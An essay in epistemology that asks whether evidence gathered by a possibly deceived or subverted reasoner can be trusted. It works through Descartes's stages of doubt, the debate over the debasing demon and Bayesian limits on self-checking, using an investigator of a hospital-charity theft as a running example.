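# Whether evidence gathered by a possibly deceived or subverted reasoner can be trusted

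## The question and the ideas it rests on

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the reasons people have for their beliefs. One of its old problems concerns a thinker who suspects that something outside her has fed her false information or tampered with her thinking. To investigate, she has to use the same mind she suspects. Philosophers usually approach the problem through imagined cases, such as deceiving demons and brains in vats, but a milder version could arise in an ordinary office.

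Suppose an investigator spends four months working out who took money from a hospital charity. She reads the ledgers, interviews nine people, compares the payments with staff calendars, and concludes that the treasurer did it. She is careful, and she rechecks all her reasoning twice and finds no mistake. Then a colleague she has good reason to trust tells her that someone may have been steering her thinking since the first week. The colleague does not know who, how, or in whose favour.

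She could have made a mistake on her own. Perhaps she misread a date in March and relied on it too heavily. This is common, and a second look often corrects it.

She could also have reasoned as well as ever, but from misleading evidence. Someone may have forged the ledger, or given her only the genuine pages that point to the treasurer. In either case, she is a *deceived* reasoner.

Someone may instead have altered her reasoning, perhaps with a drug or months of suggestion. A weak link in her reasoning now seems strong to her, and she remembers an interview slightly wrong. When she rechecks the chain, she feels she has been thorough but finds no errors. She is then a *subverted* reasoner. The *controller* is whatever outside agent or cause does the deceiving or subverting.

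The difference affects what she can do next. If she suspects a forged ledger, she can ask the bank for its own copy and compare the two, but if someone has altered her judgment, that will also affect how she reads the bank's copy. A real controller might do some of both.

### Descartes's stages of doubt

The best-known treatment of the problem is René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), in which he sets out to withhold belief from anything he can find a reason to doubt. Going through his opinions one at a time would take forever, so he questions the sources they rest on. He does this in stages and comes to doubt his reasoning only at a late stage.

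Descartes starts with the senses. They have misled him about things that are tiny or far away, and he thinks it prudent never to trust completely what has misled him once. But he can doubt a shape on the horizon and still feel sure that he is sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. To doubt that too, he would have to compare himself with madmen who insist that they are kings or that their bodies are made of glass, and he quickly drops the comparison.

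Descartes seems to have understood madness as a problem with perception rather than judgment. Leitz (2022), in *The Genealogy of Demonology*, points out that Descartes explained madness and dreams by the same cause, vapours that disturb the brain and make people see what is not in front of them. Madness still looks like an early hint of trouble in the judgment itself, since a man who thinks he is made of glass may have good eyes.

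Descartes extends his doubt by considering dreams. He has often dreamt that he was sitting dressed by this same fire while he lay undressed in bed, and he can find no certain sign that distinguishes waking from sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* separates two doubts here: that he may be dreaming now and, more drastically, that what he calls waking experience may never come from outside objects, any more than his dreams do. Neither doubt extends to arithmetic. A painter who invents a monster still has to use real colours, and Descartes argues that dreams must likewise draw on simple things such as shape and number. Physics, astronomy and medicine therefore become doubtful, but two and three still make five whether he is awake or asleep.

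So far all the trouble lies in what reaches him. The apples in the dream are unreal, but he can count them correctly.

Descartes next considers that the all-powerful God he has long believed made him could have arranged for there to be no earth or sky while he seemed to perceive both. That would still be false information. Then he asks how he knows that he does not also go wrong each time he adds two and three or counts the sides of a square. This extends his doubt from information to reasoning, because a forged ledger could give him the wrong numbers to add, but someone would have to interfere with the adding itself to make him add the right numbers wrongly every time.

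Descartes considers the reply that a good God would not let him be wrong all the time, and finds it weak. God evidently lets him be wrong sometimes, and if divine goodness ruled out constant error, it should rule out occasional error too. Leaving God out does not help. If chance or a long chain of causes produced him, Descartes says, then the less power his origin had, the more likely he is to be so defective that he is always wrong. This inference is hasty, since a blind cause is no more directed at error than at truth, but it gives him a reason for doubt, which is all he needs. It also follows that a controller need not be a person with a plan.

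The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares his position with that of someone who owns a defective calculator. Once she learns about the defect she has reason to doubt every answer, however correct it looks. The comparison helps with something otherwise puzzling, which is how anyone could doubt that two and three make five. Descartes admits that while he attends to the sum he cannot help believing it. He can only step back afterwards and ask whether a mind that produces such conviction is any good. (Leitz notes a stranger possibility. Descartes held that mathematical truths themselves depend on God's will, so a deceiver of that power might change the sum and leave the mind alone. Later in the *Meditations*, though, Descartes speaks of a God who gave him a faulty nature.)

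Descartes introduces the demon last, and its role is more modest than its fame suggests. His old opinions keep returning through habit, and he wants something to counteract them. So he resolves to suppose that a malignant demon of great power and cunning is doing everything it can to deceive him. His list of what the demon fakes includes the sky, air, earth, colours, shapes, sounds, and his own hands and eyes, but not arithmetic.

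Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Leitz argues that the demon deceives only the senses, and that only the deceiving God can cast doubt on mathematics. Hatfield, whom Leitz discusses, thinks Descartes just didn't bother to repeat himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats God and demon as one hypothesis, partly because Descartes later calls his deceiver "a God, or whatever I may call him". The wording of the First Meditation supports Leitz, and Descartes leaves mathematics out again when he sums up his doubts at the start of the Second. But nobody disputes that Descartes asks whether he could be deceived when he adds two and three, and the attack on reasoning depends on that question, whichever deceiver he has in mind.

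Religious writers before Descartes gave their demons much less power than he gave his. Radenovic and Jevtic (2024), in *Descartes’ Demon and His Powers*, discuss the early monastic writer Evagrius, whose demons wait for a weak moment and then plant a thought in the monk's mind, such as a thought about food. When the monk feels low and looks for a cure, they suggest the wrong one. This comes close to corrupting his efforts to correct himself, but he remains free to refuse, and Evagrius tells him to test remedies by distrusting any that flatter him. Thomas Aquinas thought that demons could put images before the senses but could not plant thoughts directly or bend the will. Teresa of Ávila, whose devotional writing Descartes may have read, warned her nuns about devils who muddle good and evil. These writers all believed that demons were real and that the danger was sin, whereas Descartes only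 supposes his deceiver, gives him unlimited power, and worries about knowledge.

The modern version of the demon is the brain in a vat, which a scientist keeps alive and feeds the experiences of a normal life. Both are *skeptical hypotheses*, scenarios in which everything seems as it does now but most of one's beliefs are false or badly founded. Radenovic and Jevtic argue that the vat is the milder of the two, because a scientist has finite powers and the victim is no worse off than a dreamer and can still trust arithmetic. That is fair to the usual story, but in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's version, which they quote, the scientist can also erase the victim's memory of the operation, which goes beyond supplying false data.

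Descartes is in an easier position than the investigator. He has no evidence that anyone is deceiving him, and he grants that his old opinions are still "highly probable". Extreme doubt is safe for him because, as he puts it, "the end I now seek is not action but knowledge". He goes on to argue that a perfect God exists and would not deceive him. But a credible person has warned the investigator, and she has to decide whether to accuse the treasurer.

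They share one difficulty. The American philosopher Charles Peirce objected that nobody should pretend to doubt in philosophy what he does not doubt in his heart. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers him by distinguishing doubts that shake a belief from doubts that remove its justification. The investigator may go on believing in the treasurer's guilt whatever her colleague says, but she may no longer have good reason to believe it.

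### Evidence, justification and defeaters

*Evidence* is anything a person has to go on in judging whether a claim is true. The ledgers and interviews are *first-order evidence* because they bear directly on who took the money. The colleague's warning is *higher-order evidence* because it bears on whether the investigator reasoned soundly about that evidence. Christensen (2021) gives more everyday examples, such as learning that one is drunk, sleepy, or biased toward one's own children.

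A belief has *justification* when its holder believes it on a proper basis, and a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) uses the example of Julia, who believes that her birthday is July 15. Her birth certificate and medical records give that date, and her whole family agrees. If someone wrote down the wrong day when she was born, Julia is mistaken, but nobody could fault her for it.

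Philosophers disagree about what a proper basis is. Evidentialists say that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence the person has. Reliabilists say that it must come from a *reliable* source, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs in the circumstances where the person uses it. A brain in a vat has exactly the experiences of a normal person, so many evidentialists count its beliefs as just as justified as that person's, but a reliabilist can point out that its way of forming beliefs hardly ever produces true ones.

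The same disagreement arises in the investigator's case if someone forged the ledger. An evidentialist can treat her much like Julia, while a reliabilist will object that relying on forged records is a poor way to identify thieves. If someone altered her reasoning instead, the evidentialist probably has to agree with the reliabilist, because her evidence may never have supported the conclusion, even though it seemed to her that it did.

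A *defeater* is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) describes a person who takes a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" and learns from the taste of her coffee that the bowl contained salt. Her belief in the label was reasonable until the taste gave her a stronger reason to think the label was wrong.

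Some defeaters leave open whether the belief is true. Kelp's *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* discusses someone who sees a surface that looks red and then learns that red light is shining on it. She now knows that she cannot tell its colour by looking, but it may still be red, since a red surface also looks red under red light. Philosophers call this an *undercutting* defeater. A *rebutting* defeater, like the salty coffee, gives a reason to think the belief is false.

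The colleague's warning undercuts the investigator's evidence without giving her reason to think the treasurer innocent. A controller might even have steered her toward the truth. The warning may only weaken her justification, because defeat comes in degrees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a belief can become less justified without becoming unjustified.

### Bayes' rule

To say how much less, philosophers often turn to probability. They treat a person's confidence in a claim as a number between 0 and 1. In the terms of Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, her *prior* probability is her confidence just before she learns some new evidence, and her *posterior* probability is her confidence just after. Bayes' rule connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces some of the core ideas of the approach to a paper by Thomas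 Bayes from 1763. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, and P(H given E) is the probability that someone following the rule adopts as her posterior. P(E given H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that one in ten bowls marked "sugar" in this kitchen holds salt, and that salt clumps in six bowls out of ten and sugar in two out of ten. Before anyone tastes the contents of the bowl, she notices that they have clumped. The top line is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the bottom line is 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24. Dividing gives 0.25, so the clumps have raised the probability of salt from 10 percent to 25 percent, which is enough to make tasting the contents first a sensible precaution.

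The clumps count as evidence only because salt clumps more often than sugar. If both clumped equally often, the probability would stay at 10 percent. Leitz uses this to explain why it is so hard to rule out being a brain in a vat. Everything a person could observe is exactly as probable if she is a brain in a vat as if she is not, so no observation changes the probability that she is one.

A very good forger would put the investigator in a smaller version of the same position. Her files would look the same whether the treasurer was guilty or had been skillfully framed, so they could not help her decide between the two. Her answer would then depend on how probable she thought each story was to begin with, and on any evidence she could find that the forger had not touched.

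Altered reasoning is worse. Bayes' rule tells her how to combine the numbers, but she has to supply them from her own sense of what is likely and then do the arithmetic. If a controller has changed that sense, she can follow the rule correctly and still get a bad answer. Even dividing 0.06 by 0.24, the last step in the kitchen example, is open to the doubt Descartes raised about adding two and three.

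The investigator needs to know what a controller could have changed in her and whether she would notice. She needs to know how much the warning should lower her confidence about the treasurer, given that she has only her own judgment to decide with. She would also like to know whether she could ever show that her reasoning is reliable without relying on that reasoning.

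## What an outside controller could change in a reasoner

The investigator's case against the treasurer depends on her having information and drawing sound inferences from it. Her belief in his guilt has to rest on those inferences and not on, say, a dislike of him. She also has to remember in the fourth month what she established in the first, and when she feels that she has checked a step, she must actually have checked it.

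A controller could interfere at any of these five points. The reasoner is deceived if the controller tampers only with her information, and subverted if the controller tampers at any of the other four points. What she could still discover depends a good deal on where the controller tampered.

### Incoming information

A controller can mislead an investigator as effectively with genuine papers as with forged ones. Suppose the treasurer, the chairman and the bookkeeper each signed ten odd-looking payments, but the controller shows the investigator only the treasurer's. The bank will confirm that every page is genuine, and she will correctly conclude that the treasurer signed ten suspicious payments. She will mistakenly single out the treasurer only because she has no other payments to compare these with.

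Her reasoning and memory are unimpaired, so she can use them to find the fraud. She can ask who else signed payments, look for missing page numbers, or talk to a witness whom the controller did not expect her to find. These checks require some source outside the controller's reach. A brain in a vat has no such source, but a controller in a hospital charity would have trouble influencing everyone.

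### Inference

Reasoning can also fail between one thought and the next, even when each thought is in order. In *Scepticism and Dreaming*, the philosopher Crispin Wright (1991) imagines a subject who can understand each statement in a sophisticated proof but cannot follow the argument that connects them. Under hypnotic suggestion, he still goes through the whole proof with complete confidence and a strong sense of familiarity.

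Wright does not say which proof, but Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number can serve as an example. If the list of primes ended, we could multiply all the primes on it together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list would leave a remainder of one, so none of them would divide it exactly, and some prime would have to be missing from the list. The subject understands each of these statements but does not see why the remainder matters. The conclusion comes to his mind next only because the hypnotist arranged it.

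In Wright's account, following a proof requires a person to accept each line partly because he has noticed what in the earlier lines supports it. The noticing must help cause the acceptance. In the hypnotised subject, the suggestion causes the acceptance instead, so hypnosis has not given him even a temporary talent for mathematics. Two people could therefore have exactly the same thoughts in the same order and feel equally sure of them, although only one of them was reasoning.

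Neither of them could tell which one he was by attending to his thoughts. Suppose the hypnotist adds to the script the line, "I accept this because I see that it follows." The subject now has a thought about what causes his thinking, but suggestion produced that thought too, just as a machine can print "I wrote this by hand." Wright allows that a train of thought may include a claim about its own causes, but he denies that the thoughts themselves can make the claim's truth evident. A person has to infer where an experience came from, and the experience is at best one piece of evidence.

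Wright thinks Descartes's doubt about dreams shows that he understood this about perception, but that he missed the same point about thought when he later treated clarity and distinctness as marks of sound reasoning.

Mathematicians sometimes dream that they have proved something and wake to find that the "proof" was not even well formed. But a sleeper might also reason correctly, so Wright defines a state that excludes reasoning altogether. A person is *maundering* when nothing in her experience would lead a normal, reflective person to suspect trouble, yet her state rules out the causes that real perception and real reasoning need. The hypnotised subject meets only part of this definition if he can still see the page in front of him. Wright uses the idea of maundering to turn a familiar skeptical argument against itself.

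Being able to see the page helps the subject a good deal. Wright mentions Wittgenstein's idea that whether someone has followed a proof depends partly on what he can do afterwards. If a friend asks the subject what would go wrong if the proof didn't add one, he will probably get stuck unless the hypnotist foresaw the question, and he can notice that he is stuck. A maunderer could not take this test, because she would not really be hearing the question.

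The investigator could show her written reasoning to a colleague, who may spot a weak step that a controller has made feel strong to her. If the controller has instead made her accept a good step without understanding it, the written reasoning will look perfect and the conclusion may well be true, but she would have accepted a bad step just as confidently.

### The basis of a belief

People can have excellent evidence for a belief but hold it for some other reason. Suppose the ledgers show that the treasurer took the money, and the investigator understands them, but she decided he was guilty in the first week because he was rude to her. She would have blamed him even if the ledgers had cleared him, so her belief does not rest on the evidence.

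In *The debasing demon* (2010), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon that can leave a person's beliefs true and spoil only what they rest on. To *debase* a belief is to make it rest on a bad basis while it seems to its holder to rest on a good one. In Schaffer's example, the demon makes him believe, through a blind guess or wishful thinking, that he has hands, and leaves him with the impression that he believes it because he can see them.

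Bondy and Carter's *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon* lists the three claims that Schaffer relies on: knowledge requires a belief produced on the proper basis of evidence, any belief can be produced on an improper basis, and a belief produced that way can always seem later to have had a proper one. If these claims are right, Schaffer's demon threatens more knowledge than Descartes's did. Descartes could be sure that he existed, since he had to exist to be deceived. But he might have come to believe it by guessing, in which case, according to Schaffer, he would not know it.

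Schaffer does not conclude that nobody knows anything. That conclusion would need two more premises, which Bondy and Carter state explicitly: we cannot rule out the demon, and knowledge requires us to rule it out.

Bondy and Carter think the demon is impossible, because no good account of what it is for a belief to rest on a reason leaves room for it. On one account, a belief rests on any reason its holder takes to be a good one. The usual example in support is a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent because the tarot cards favour it. The cards prompt him to re-examine the evidence, and he sees that it proves the client innocent, but only his faith in the cards keeps him believing it against public opinion. Many people still want to call his belief justified. On this account, the demon defeats itself, because as soon as it persuades its victim that he believes he has hands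 because he sees them, his belief does rest on seeing them.

On the rival account, a belief rests on whatever reason causes or sustains it. An example from Alvin Plantinga shows why this needs a restriction. A man suddenly sees Silvia, gets rattled, drops his tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Silvia helped cause the belief but was not his reason for it. Bondy and Carter adopt a proposal that the reason must also cause the belief through the exercise of one of the believer's own cognitive traits. A microwave exercises its power to heat when it boils water normally, but not when it catches fire and the flames boil the water. They argue that the demon's meddling is like the fire, so the victim's belief never rested on the bad reason.

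Cunningham (2019), in *The basis of debasing scepticism*, defends the possibility of the debasing demon. The demon can make its victim believe something out of a wish or a prejudice, without giving him even a bad reason. If a belief must come from the believer's own cognitive traits to have a proper basis, the demon can debase it by bypassing those traits. The view that taking something to be a good reason for a belief is enough to base the belief on it already has trouble with ordinary self-deception, because prejudiced people often cite respectable evidence and sincerely think it is why they hold their beliefs. Any exception that covers them will also cover the demon's victim. Cunningham seems right to me about this.

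Bondy and Carter take another argument from the philosopher Adam Leite. They suggest that when someone sincerely declares her reason for a belief, the declaration itself makes it her reason, as well as reporting a fact about her mind. She also commits herself to the reason and opens herself to criticism if it is a poor one. Cunningham replies with a case from Christopher Peacocke. An academic judges, on excellent evidence, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she does not believe it. She seems to herself to draw a conclusion from the evidence, but the apparent inference has no effect on what she believes. A demon could supply apparent inferences of this sort, much as Wright's hypnotist does.

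Conee (2015), in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted*, grants that someone could debase our beliefs without our being able to detect it by introspection, but denies that this adds to any reason for thinking we lack knowledge. He points out that we often have a marked impression of relying on the evidence when we draw a conclusion. He also points out that beliefs and evidence go together. For example, people believe they are sitting when they have the sensations of sitting, and a good explanation is that the sensations produce the belief. Cunningham answers that a debased thinker would have the same impressions, and would have to trust them to notice that her beliefs and evidence go together.

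Conee's pattern is still useful to the investigator because she has a particular suspicion to look into. If her dated notes show that her confidence rose when evidence came in against the treasurer and fell when a staff calendar gave him an alibi, she was probably responding to the evidence. If she named him in the first week and her confidence hasn't changed since, her suspicion probably came from something other than the evidence.

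Ballantyne and Evans (2013), in *Schaffer's Demon*, argue that debasing can threaten knowledge only if a plausible thesis about justification is false. *Open Problems*, a survey of the debate, identifies the thesis as Transparency, on which a person settles whether she is justified in believing something by settling whether it is true. On this view, the investigator should decide whether to believe the treasurer is guilty by finding out who moved the money, and the fact that her belief began as a grudge has no bearing on that. According to *Open Problems*, this objection applies too late, because the demon interferes while she is still finding out. Going back to the ledgers, as Transparency recommends, is sensible, but it will help only if the evidence can affect her belief this time.

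Several other critics object that the argument needs a premise many philosophers reject, that anyone who knows something can also know that she knows it. Cunningham rebuilds the argument without that premise. To believe something for a reason, a person must be able to infer the belief from the reason. Inferring is a simple mental action, and it must be possible for someone to know that she is performing it. But a real inference and an apparent one seem the same to her. To know that she had drawn a real one, she would first have to rule out the demon, and she has no way to do that. So she cannot perform such actions at all, and none of her beliefs rests on a reason. Cunningham does not accept this conclusion, and allows that the argument may only show that one of its assumptions is false. An obvious candidate is the assumption that she must first rule out the demon.

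Raleigh's *On Being Debased* (2025) offers a new way to resist the skeptical argument and examines its links to some potentially controversial principles. Janvid's *The Debasing Demon Resurrected* (2024) defends the demon and compares its workings with implicit bias. A manager might reject an applicant because of his surname while sincerely believing that his limited experience was the reason. It is uncertain how far such biases are hidden from the people who have them. The psychologist Inzlicht notes in *Where were you when you first learned about implicit bias?* that people predict their own scores on implicit bias tests surprisingly well. But a manager could know that she has a bias without knowing that it decided this case.

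Janvid and *Open Problems* disagree about whether the demon's victim still has good reasons available to her. Janvid holds that she does but fails to base her belief on them, which is enough to deprive her of knowledge. *Open Problems* counters that a reason the demon will never let her use is hardly available to her. The answer may depend on whether the interference has stopped. If a controller planted a grudge in the investigator's first week and then left her alone, she can return to the ledgers and believe what they support. If the controller is still interfering, she may read the ledgers correctly and go on believing for some other reason.

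### Memory of earlier steps

Schaffer's demon must also interfere with its victim's memory, since the victim must later have the wrong impression of how the belief arose. Memory is easy to manipulate because people routinely remember a conclusion but forget the grounds for it. Bondy and Carter mention the belief that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, which many people are justified in holding although they could not say where they learned it.

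A long investigation works the same way. In the fourth month, an investigator who remembers clearing the bookkeeper in the third week relies on that memory without repeating the work. If a controller planted the memory, her reasoning from it may be faultless and still lead her to the wrong person. The philosopher Susanna Rinard uses a scenario in which memory of earlier reasoning is unreliable in an argument about skepticism.

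A planted memory can also be accurate. In Wright's example, someone with a tune in her head, however vivid and correct, is remembering how it sounded only if hearing it earlier helped to put it there. If a controller planted a correct memory of an interview, the investigator would have the right words in her head, but they would not have got there in a reliable way.

A reasoner who doubts her memories of an interview could compare them with her notes, a recording, or the recollections of the person she interviewed. If they conflicted, she would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether a controller or ordinary forgetting was to blame. If someone had altered the notes to match, she would again face the problem of forged information and would need a source that the controller had not touched.

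### The sense of having checked

People usually stop checking when they feel they have checked enough. A controller could produce that feeling early, or without any checking at all. This would keep existing mistakes from being caught, though it would create no new ones. If the investigator misread a date in March on her own, a controller who wanted the treasurer blamed would only have to make her feel she had rechecked it.

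Wright states a principle that explains what she loses. A procedure cannot support a belief more strongly than the person's independent grounds for thinking that she carried it out properly. In his example, someone who has reason to think she measured a skirting board carelessly should trust her figure of twelve feet correspondingly less. Likewise, if the investigator's only evidence that she did her two rechecks properly is a feeling of thoroughness, they can support her case no more strongly than that feeling supports the belief that she did them properly.

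A reasoner who really checks her work often leaves traces. Adding up a column again may leave pencilled totals, and a call to the bank should appear on the phone bill. If she remembers making the call but the bill doesn't list it, she has reason to doubt her memory, which her sense of having checked could not have given her. The traces show only that she did something, though, since she could have gone through the totals without paying attention.

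### Control without error

Outside control of a reasoner need not lead to error. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (Sankey, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A surgeon implants a small device in the head of a man called Truetemp. A sensor on his scalp, no bigger than a pinhead and unnoticed by him, measures the temperature, and the device makes him think of the figure. The device is very accurate, so his beliefs about the temperature are true and reliably formed.

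Lehrer meant the case as a counterexample to reliabilism. Truetemp's beliefs come from a reliable source, yet many readers feel that he is not justified in holding them. *Reliabilism Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* challenges that reaction with studies of real people who acquired new perceptual faculties. They went through a long and difficult adaptation, which reorganised their neural circuitry and gave them new skills. The paper argues that a realistic Truetemp would have to go through the same process, and that once readers picture him having done so, they no longer find his beliefs unjustified.

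Whichever side is right about justification, the surgeon has determined what Truetemp believes about the temperature, and those beliefs are true. Learning about the device would not by itself show him that they were wrong. He would want to know what the surgeon built it to do. A surgeon who set it to read five degrees too high would control him in the same way, and the false beliefs might come to him just as easily. Truetemp could check for such an error by comparing his beliefs with a thermometer.

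The investigator does not know which way a controller might be steering her, so she has reason to look for independent evidence wherever one could have interfered.

| Point of attack | What the controller changes | What can stay intact | What the victim could still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming information | Forges or selects the evidence | Inference, memory and checking | Gaps and conflicts, using a source beyond the controller's reach |
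| Inference | Makes a bad step feel right, or a good one come to mind without understanding | The premises, and sometimes a true conclusion | That she cannot explain the step or apply it elsewhere |
| Basis of a belief | Makes the belief rest on a guess, wish or prejudice | The truth of the belief and the evidence for it | Whether her confidence has followed the evidence |
| Memory of earlier steps | Plants or alters memories of past work | Present reasoning | Conflicts with notes, recordings or other people |
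| Sense of having checked | Supplies the feeling without the checking | The original reasoning, including any mistakes | Whether the check left traces |

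## Why checks that catch errors can miss a controller

Suppose an investigator rechecks her reasoning twice and finds no mistake. This is evidence that she made no mistakes of her own, but it may not be evidence that no one is controlling her reasoning. That depends on how likely her reasoning would be to pass the same checks if someone were controlling it.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose she puts the chance of an accidental fault in her reasoning at 1 percent. A recheck catches 90 percent of such faults, so faulty reasoning passes one time in ten, and sound reasoning always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault after one pass is:

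0.1 × 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.001

Passing the first recheck cut the chance from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. Passing a second would cut it to about 0.01 percent, if the second recheck were just as good at catching whatever the first one missed.

Now suppose the 1 percent is the chance of a controller who makes every check pass. The only change is that 0.1 becomes 1:

1 × 0.01 ÷ (1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.01

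She is still at 1 percent, and a hundred more rechecks would not change that. The recheck catches slips as well as it did before, but a pass is now equally likely with or without a controller, so it cannot help her tell whether there is one.

She may well worry about both error and control. If she starts with a 1 percent chance of each, one pass lowers the total from 2 percent to about 1.1 percent, and nearly all of what remains is the chance of control. Further rechecking can keep lowering the chance of error, but it leaves the chance of control where it was.

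Sound reasoners also sometimes fail their own checks, because they misread a good step or add up a column wrongly the second time. Suppose the chance of control starts at 1 percent, sound reasoning passes a check 95 percent of the time, and controlled reasoning always passes. A single pass then raises the chance of control to only 1.05 percent. But if each check independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, ten passes in a row raise it to 1.7 percent, fifty to about 12 percent, and ninety to about 50 percent.

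Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found in *Too good to be true* that the same effect can set in much sooner. They considered police line-ups, using figures from experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. Witnesses picked him 52 percent of the time when he was there. When he was absent, each witness had about a 13 percent chance of picking the innocent suspect. They then added a 1 percent chance that the whole line-up was biased, in which case each witness would pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not he was guilty.

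If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 percent, after three witnesses have all picked him. A fourth witness who agrees lowers it, and by the tenth it is about 59 percent. Honest witnesses who are right only half the time should have disagreed by then, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges condemned him. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that the court had to wait overnight in the hope of finding new points in his favour. The judges also talked to one another, so their votes were not independent. But the rule could have been sensible even if the court had not worked out the statistics.

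### Evidence handed on

The hospital's board has an easier problem than the investigator. When it receives her report, the board wonders whether someone controlled her, but it has no reason to doubt its own thinking. It can therefore ask how much her evidence is worth, given some chance that a controller produced it.

Call that chance *c*. Suppose that it is the same whether or not the treasurer is guilty, and that a controller would have produced this report in either case. H is the hypothesis that the treasurer took the money, and E is the report. The board can compare how probable the report is if he is guilty with how probable it is if he is innocent:

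[c + (1 − c) × P(E given H, without control)] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × P(E given not-H, without control)]

The result is the factor by which the report should multiply the odds of guilt, which are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. The numerator is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1. The denominator cannot be less than *c*, because a controller would have produced the report even if the treasurer were innocent. So however good the evidence looks, the factor cannot exceed 1/*c*.

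Suppose that an uncontrolled investigator would produce a report like this 90 percent of the time if the treasurer were guilty and once in a thousand times if he were innocent. With no chance of control, the report would multiply the odds of guilt by 900. With a 5 percent chance of control, the probability of the report is 0.905 if he is guilty and about 0.051 if he is innocent, so the factor falls to about 18. The table shows the results for other chances of control, assuming the board began with a one in three chance that the treasurer did it because three people signed payments.

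| Chance of control | Upper limit (1/*c*) | Actual factor | Chance that the treasurer is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 900 | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 450 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 82 | 98% |
| 5% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 49% |

The board can place limited trust in evidence from an investigator who may be controlled. If there is a 5 percent chance that she is, her report still raises the probability that the treasurer is guilty from one in three to 90 percent. That might justify suspending him while someone else investigates, but it would be a poor basis for sending him to prison.

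The board cannot overcome this limit by asking her for more reports of the same kind. If she wrote a second report as strong as the first, and the same controller, if there was one, would have arranged both, the two together would multiply the odds by only about 16. That is slightly less than the 18 from the first report alone, because a sound investigator would sometimes fail to reach the same conclusion twice. But if the second report came from another investigator, with a separate 5 percent chance of being controlled, and the reports were otherwise independent, the two factors of 18 would multiply to more than 300.

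Courts face a version of this problem with DNA. A laboratory may report a match on a profile that only one person in a billion shares, but laboratories also switch and contaminate samples. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, calculated how much such mistakes weaken the evidence from a match. Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a large database, and the odds that he left the sample were 1 to 1,000 before the match. If the laboratory would report a false match once in 10,000 times, the odds after the match are only 10 to 1 in favour. If it would do so once in a hundred times, they are 10 to 1 against, and the rarity of the profile hardly affects either result.

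*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies similar reasoning to scientific calculations. A report might put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is, a reader should put the overall chance at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The paper sets deliberate fraud aside, but the calculation would be the same if fraud caused the flaw. Its remedy is a second, independent argument, which reduces the doubt without removing it. With fraud, the reader would also have to ask whether the same person could have tampered with both arguments.

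### Whether the intention matters

None of these calculations includes anyone's intentions. Gunn and colleagues count a line-up as biased whether the police steered the witness toward the suspect or the suspect just happened to look more like the culprit than the others did. William Thompson and his colleagues write of DNA evidence that "it makes little difference what causes a false match". The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* lists tampering alongside contamination and laboratory error as things that can make a tiny match probability irrelevant.

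Accidents can defeat a check. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA fully from the attacker's and mistook the mixture for one person's profile, which happened to match Durham's. Repeating the test might well have repeated the mistake. He went free in 1997, after tests of other parts of the DNA excluded him.

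People can also end up with one-sided evidence through their own habits. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) considers people who ignore weak evidence because their capacity to process it is limited. If the evidence for a theory is rare but strong and the evidence against it is common but weak, they will see mostly confirmation whether or not the theory is true. Someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would learn nothing from such evidence. The investigator may have biased her own evidence in this way if she kept the one damning bank slip and threw out thirty small signs that the treasurer was honest.

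A controller is no worse than an accident if both would make the same checks pass equally often. This is rarely the case, because a controller can take the check into account when choosing what to do. Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where computers often need to know whether a very large number is prime. Each round of a common test, Rabin-Miller, has at least a three in four chance of catching a number that is not prime, and the test does far better than that on numbers picked at random. But an adversary who supplies the number can look for one on which the test does as badly as possible, so its good record on random numbers doesn't show how well it will do on the adversary's.

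The usual answer is to run more rounds. After 64 of them, even a badly chosen number has only one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing, if the computer works properly. Gunn and colleagues estimate that in a month there is about one chance in four trillion that a stray memory error will leave the program accepting numbers it should reject. That risk is vastly larger than one in 2¹²⁸, and more rounds on the same machine do not reduce it. A memory error defeats the test in a different way from an adversary and requires no intent.

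The same difference affects where the investigator can get her numbers. She could measure how often rechecking catches accidental slips by planting similar ones in old files and counting how many she finds. But controllers who were never caught don't appear in anyone's records, and one who learned that she had begun checking phone bills could start making phone calls.

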